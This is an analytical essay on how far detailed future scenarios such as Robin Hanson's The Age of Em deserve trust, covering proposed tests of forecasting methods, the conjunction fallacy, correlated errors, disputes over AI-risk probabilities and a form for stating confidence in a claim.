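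Hanson defends his approach by distinguishing weather from climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but scientists can predict how carbon emissions will shift the range of weather for decades. In Overcoming Bias' *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, he complains that Farrell treats all social prediction like forecasting the weather on a particular day. The distinction is good, and Tetlock's results on nuclear weapons fit it, since most of the countries that later built them had looked likely to. But climate scientists can test their models against measurements from past decades, and nobody has yet done the equivalent for a forecast that derives a society from one new technology.

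### A direct test of the method

Such a test is possible because we know the effects of many past inventions. For a test based on the car, the organisers would give a group of analysts the social science of 1900, including Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, census figures, and studies of what railways and trams had done to cities. They would tell the analysts to assume that by 1950 more than half of American families own a machine that carries five people at 80 km an hour. The analysts would then work out the consequences, as Hanson does, and write 40 precise claims about American life in 1950, each with a probability. The claims might cover where people live, how far they travel to work, how they shop and court, and how many die on the roads.

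The main difficulty is hindsight. Anyone alive today knows about suburbs and drive-in cinemas, and could work backwards to a theory that predicts them. The organisers could disguise the inventions or choose obscure ones. They could also use a language model trained only on texts written before 1900, although it might be bad at economics.

Another way to avoid hindsight is to score forecasts written before the events. The sociologist William Ogburn published *The Social Effects of Aviation* in 1946, so judges could compare his conclusions with the later effects of cheap air travel. Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) is an earlier example of this approach, looking back at the telephone.

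The score would mean little without comparison groups. One group could extend the trends of 1900, and another could consist of novelists, to test whether Kuznets was right. A third could describe 1950 based on an invention that never caught on, such as a cheap family airship. If that description scored as well as the one based on the car, deriving a society from the right technology would have added nothing.

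A single invention would not be enough, because if the analysts got 24 of their 40 claims right and the trend-followers got 20, luck could easily explain the difference. With 20 inventions and 800 claims, a result of 480 against 400 would be much more convincing, even though claims about the same invention tend to succeed or fail together. Results could also be compared by subject. If claims about prices and cities did well while those about marriage and religion did badly, readers would know which chapters of *The Age of Em* to take more seriously.

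A good result might still not carry over to ems, because the car changed what people did without changing who did the work. Some of Hanson's readers told him that nobody can foresee the behaviour of creatures much smarter than us. In the book's last chapter, *Finale*, he replies that if that were true, social scientists would be worse at predicting smart people than other people, and he thinks they aren't. His reply is fair for ems about as clever as the best human workers, but less convincing for minds well outside the human range. The organisers could get a little closer to the em case by including changes to the workforce itself, such as mass schooling or the tractors that replaced farm horses.

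## How much confidence a scenario deserves

Nobody has run such a test, so readers have to decide how far to trust a scenario, and it helps to separate two numbers. Premise probability is the chance that the scenario's starting assumption comes true. Conditional accuracy is the share of the scenario's claims that would be right if it did. A careful book about an unlikely technology could have a premise probability of 5 per cent and a conditional accuracy of 60 per cent. A reader who hears only one figure will trust the book far too little or far too much.

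### Hanson's stated odds

In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg quotes the numbers Hanson puts on his own forecast in the book. Hanson gives the exact scenario a chance "much less than one in a thousand". He expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without assuming them. When Hanson later quoted the same passage in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he gave the last figure as 5 per cent.

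If the book were useless whenever its assumptions failed, 10 per cent would imply a one in three chance that they hold, and 5 per cent a one in six chance. This inference is rough because Hanson says "at least" each time. The 30 per cent is also a conditional chance of being useful, which differs slightly from conditional accuracy, because an analysis can usefully inform someone about em wages even if half its predictions about em cities are wrong.

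In the later post, Hanson raised his unconditional estimate to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He argued that mental work is so varied that software would take it over gradually, leaving plenty for ems to do whenever they arrived. The main threat to this view was a single team suddenly inventing AI that could do nearly everything, a possibility he called "pretty crazy". He also thought the scenario would stay relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income.

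But the claim Hanson offered to bet on is easier to satisfy than the 80 per cent suggests. The claim is that once ems become as cheap as the median human worker, em work will earn more than X per cent of world income within D doublings of the economy. This assumes that cheap ems will arrive, so someone who thought they would probably never exist could accept it. Hanson also leaves X and D blank.

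Hanson's premise depends more on the order in which technologies arrive than on the date. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he says that ems could take many centuries, as long as they come before human-level AI built by the usual methods. He has bet on this at even odds with Joshua Fox, and the loser will pay whatever $3,000 invested in a stock-market fund is then worth. Hanson wins if ems control more computing power than other machine intelligence does when machines at or above human level first control more of it than people do. He backs ems because complex systems adapted to one another, such as languages and legal codes, are very hard to redesign from scratch, and copying a brain would preserve all its detail.

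Other forecasters disagree with Hanson. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about a similar bet he had made with Hanson. In the autumn of 2024, 71 forecasters together gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning.

### Why study an unlikely scenario

Hanson argues that a scenario with a 3 per cent chance is still worth reading about. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that if the future deserves a hundred books, each scenario with at least a 1 per cent chance deserves one. A hundred books would be enough, since at most a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios can each have a chance that high.

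Whether a scenario passes this test, though, depends on how narrowly one defines it. "Ems come first" may pass, while "ems come first, in lightly regulated markets, and live in a few dense cities" may not. Hanson would reply that his analysis is relevant to many similar scenarios, so he can count their combined probability. That is reasonable for the claims that hold in all of them.

Sandberg's reason for analysing a society of ems (emulated human brains) is that it is somewhat easier to predict than one run by minds designed from scratch. That makes the analysis more likely to succeed without making ems more likely to arrive.

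### The arithmetic of detail

A wrong claim can ruin a scenario or hardly matter, depending on what relies on it. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance, and the steps are independent. The chance that all ten happen is

0.9^10 = 0.35

At 80 per cent a step, it is 11 per cent. These figures support the sceptics' complaint about step-by-step stories such as *AI 2027*.

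Multiplying can also make a future look less likely than it is, especially when a forecaster divides it into many steps. The right number for each step is its chance given that the earlier steps have happened, which is often higher than its chance alone. Once engineers have cheap computers and good brain scans, for example, investors have more reason to pay for models of brain cells. There may also be more than one way to achieve a step, which raises its chance. If either of two independent methods would be enough, and each has a 70 per cent chance of working, the step has a 91 per cent chance.

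Side details are different because nothing else depends on them. If a book contains a hundred independent side details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, about 70 of them will be right. The chance that all hundred are right is about one in three quadrillion. Even with only 20 such details, the chance that all are right is below one in a thousand, so Hanson's low odds for his exact scenario don't show that his forecast is bad.

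### Errors that arrive together

In practice, the claims in a scenario often share assumptions. Suppose all hundred details depend on a guess about what kind of people employers copy, and the guess has a 75 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each detail has a 90 per cent chance. If it is wrong, each has a 10 per cent chance. The average is still 70, since 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70, but the likely results are very different:

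| | Independent details | Details that share the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Average number right | 70 | 70 |
| Usual result | 61 to 79 | About 90 or about 10 |
| Chance that fewer than half are right | Less than 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 4 |

Caplan's complaint about docile workers concerns Hanson's assumption about who gets copied. Many of Hanson's claims about em families and em religion share that assumption, so they could all be wrong if it is.

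### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, yet people often judge the longer story more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiments on it in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

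Some critics suspect that the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". That can't explain another experiment in the same paper, in which each person saw only one version of the question. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983, and another how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two countries to suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, and they judged the two events together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

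Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. Before the American election of 1976, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. In a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), some householders imagined having cable television, while others only heard about its benefits. Later, 47 per cent of those who had imagined it subscribed, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

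Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely only if it is easy to picture. Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked them to imagine catching it. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to get it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. *AI 2027* might therefore seem likelier than it should, because its scenes, such as tense committee meetings, are easy to picture. *The Age of Em* might seem less likely than it should, because few people can easily picture a worker a millimetre tall who thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do.

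Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) accepts that Hanson's stated odds are modest but objects that his level of detail implies more confidence than those odds do. The experiments support this worry, and Hanson states the odds only once in a book that is detailed throughout.

### What detail is good for

According to Sandberg, scenario planners answer the charge that detailed scenarios commit the conjunction fallacy by saying that nobody should read a scenario in isolation. They write several, and the details help readers explore the range of possibilities. This is a fair defence of the British government's five scenarios, but it doesn't apply to Hanson, who worked out only one in depth.

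A better defence of Hanson's detail is that it exposes mistakes. He wrote, for example, that ems never get physically sick and so lack a common excuse for avoiding things they don't want to do. In *Hanson's Predictions*, where he audited five pages, Caplan asked why computer viruses couldn't trouble ems as germs trouble us. He also found the claim puzzling given Hanson's own discussion of "software rot", the decay of software as people keep changing it. Nobody could have raised these objections if Hanson had written only that life as an em would be pleasant.

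Detail also makes it possible to check a forecast. Nobody could settle a bet on whether AI will "transform the economy". The terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) show how much detail is needed. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other win if it doesn't. The parties measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a deep recession wouldn't count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which is a good bet if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent.

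Precise questions also help separate a scenario's conclusions from its premise. Caplan has bet that world output will not exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30 per cent in any year before 2043. The Metaculus forecasters gave him an 88 per cent chance of winning, which leaves 12 per cent for explosive growth. Since they gave ems only a 3 per cent chance of coming first, most of that 12 per cent must come from futures in which ems do not come first.

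### When the model may be wrong

A forecast based on a model also needs an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model of the labour market implies a 95 per cent chance that wages will fall, and a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the model is sound. Let q be the chance that wages fall if it isn't. Then

P(wages fall) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × q = 0.57 + 0.4 × q

The answer could be anywhere from 57 to 97 per cent, depending on q, which forecasters cannot get from the model. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Nick Bostrom argues that forecasters' final probabilities must account for the possibility that their model is wrong. He adds that this possibility often matters more than anything else when the risk is a small chance of a great disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in principle, but point out that this makes the final number a guess, because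 forecasters cannot use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by looking for claims that still hold when the assumptions change. Sandberg suggests first varying plausible inputs to see how robust the scenario is, then looking for the smallest change that would overturn it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson briefly considers about a dozen variations, including faster progress in software AI, laws that restrict copying, smaller cities and computers that are harder to secure.

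Caplan's audit amounts to a test of this kind, because he asked how each claim would fare if employers copied only docile, robot-like people:

| Hanson's claim | Caplan's judgement if ems are robot-like |
|---|---|
| Firms drop inefficient methods more quickly | Holds even more strongly |
| Few humans can earn wages in competition with ems | Holds |
| Ems leave human property alone | Holds, and better than with Hanson's own ems |
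| Copies of one person organise themselves as a clan | Fails, because they belong to their owners' teams |
| The human share of wealth becomes small | Fails, because humans own everything, including the ems |

The forecast that humans lose their wages therefore still holds when a changed assumption reverses the forecast of who owns the economy. It might not hold under an effective worldwide limit on copying, so a claim needs to hold under several such changes. Even then, forecasters can test only the assumptions someone has thought to change, and they usually change them one at a time.

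### Whether AI risk has a reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI and argue that all three fail.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, called a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

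Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory of how the event happens. Astronomers do this for asteroid impacts, because they know how the frequency of impacts varies with size, but nobody has such a theory for AI.

That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates near zero.

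A good record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by their Brier scores, and still about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

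Tetlock has argued that forecasters can use reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro when people wondered whether Greece would, but forecasters could draw on many failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. His argument is convincing for parts of an AI scenario, such as whether rival governments will sign a treaty. It is less convincing for the overall chance of extinction, which also depends on what superintelligent AI would do, and nobody has any record of that.

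A reader of the essay made a different objection, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and the reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk small.

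Their objection is weaker against Hanson's economics. They support forecasts of AI's economic effects, and economists have studied many cases in which large numbers of new workers arrived or machines replaced existing workers. These cases are a poor reference class because none involved workers that anyone could copy in minutes, but they still provide some evidence.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

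*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes a way to state how much a probability leaves unknown. Its example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. At least one side has a star and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. An estimate of 1/3, based only on the three sides you have seen, leaves out that range.

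Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a claim. He calls the 4/6 Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. An expert can state both by dividing her confidence into three parts that add up to 1: C for the evidence that the event will happen, N for the evidence that it won't, and I for ignorance. Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

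probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

Experts can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 25 per cent chance might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0, with no ignorance. She might also mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, because she has hardly any evidence and thinks almost anything could happen. A government might prepare for the catastrophe in the first case and fund research in the second.

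Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are easy to ask, and they could show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about how much they don't know.

The mathematics for combining several experts' answers is less satisfactory. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent confident of a catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20 per cent confident. If both assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give different and sometimes strange results. He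 also accepts that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable".

### What 23 per cent meant

Even a carefully collected number can take on a different meaning when it is reported. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress.

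The institute had asked the experts a different question, namely what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

The scenario that best matches the world may still not match it closely. If progress is a line with the slow scenario at 1, the moderate one at 2 and the rapid one at 3, a world at 2.6 is closest to the rapid scenario but falls well short of it. The chance that "rapid" is the best match can therefore be much higher than the chance that AI does everything the rapid scenario describes.

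A predicted share of votes is also not a probability. One expert might be certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", and so give it no chance of being the most popular choice. Another might see a 23 per cent chance that everyone chooses it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody does. Both would predict a share of 23 per cent. With three options, the winner needs at least a third of the votes, so that prediction is consistent with any chance of winning from zero to 69 per cent.

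A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised both problems, and a forum writer called titotal described the mistake about shares in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the report now says the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will say that AI "most closely mirrors" a rapid scenario matching some of the claims. That wording is accurate but much harder to put in a headline. Hanson's 30 per cent can be misread in a similar way, because somebody has to decide when a future is close enough to his scenario for the book to have been useful.

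### A form for reporting confidence

A forecaster could prevent much of this confusion by filling in a short form for each important claim. The example below uses Hanson's prediction about em wages. The 3 per cent figure comes from the Metaculus forecasters, and the weights for evidence and ignorance are illustrative judgements.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Once copies of about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, almost all em wages are within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities |
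| How could someone check it? | In the first year after that point, employers pay less than four times this cost for at least 90% of paid em working hours |
| What is the premise? | Cheap ems arrive before software AI that can do the same jobs |
| How likely is the premise? | About 3%, from forecasts made in 2024 about a similar question |
| If it comes true, what supports the claim? | Copying is cheap, and lenders profit from making more copies while wages stay high (C = 0.45) |
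| What counts against it? | Too few people may agree to copies, and training costs may keep some prices up (N = 0.15) |
| How much is ignorance? | Nobody has observed a market for workers who can be copied (I = 0.40) |
| How likely is the claim if the premise comes true? | 75%, with a Belief of 45% and a Plausibility of 85% |
| How likely are both to come true? | About 2% |
| Which assumptions does it share with other claims? | Competitive markets and no effective limit on copying |
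| Which changes does it survive? | Docile ems, but not a strictly enforced worldwide limit on copying |

The 75 per cent and the 2 per cent apply to different questions. The 2 per cent should not reassure an employee who wants to know whether her own pay is at risk, because software AI could also lower her pay, and that claim needs a separate form. Hanson wrote "almost all" wages without giving a figure, so the line about checking also requires someone to choose between 90 per cent and 99 per cent before the first em is paid.
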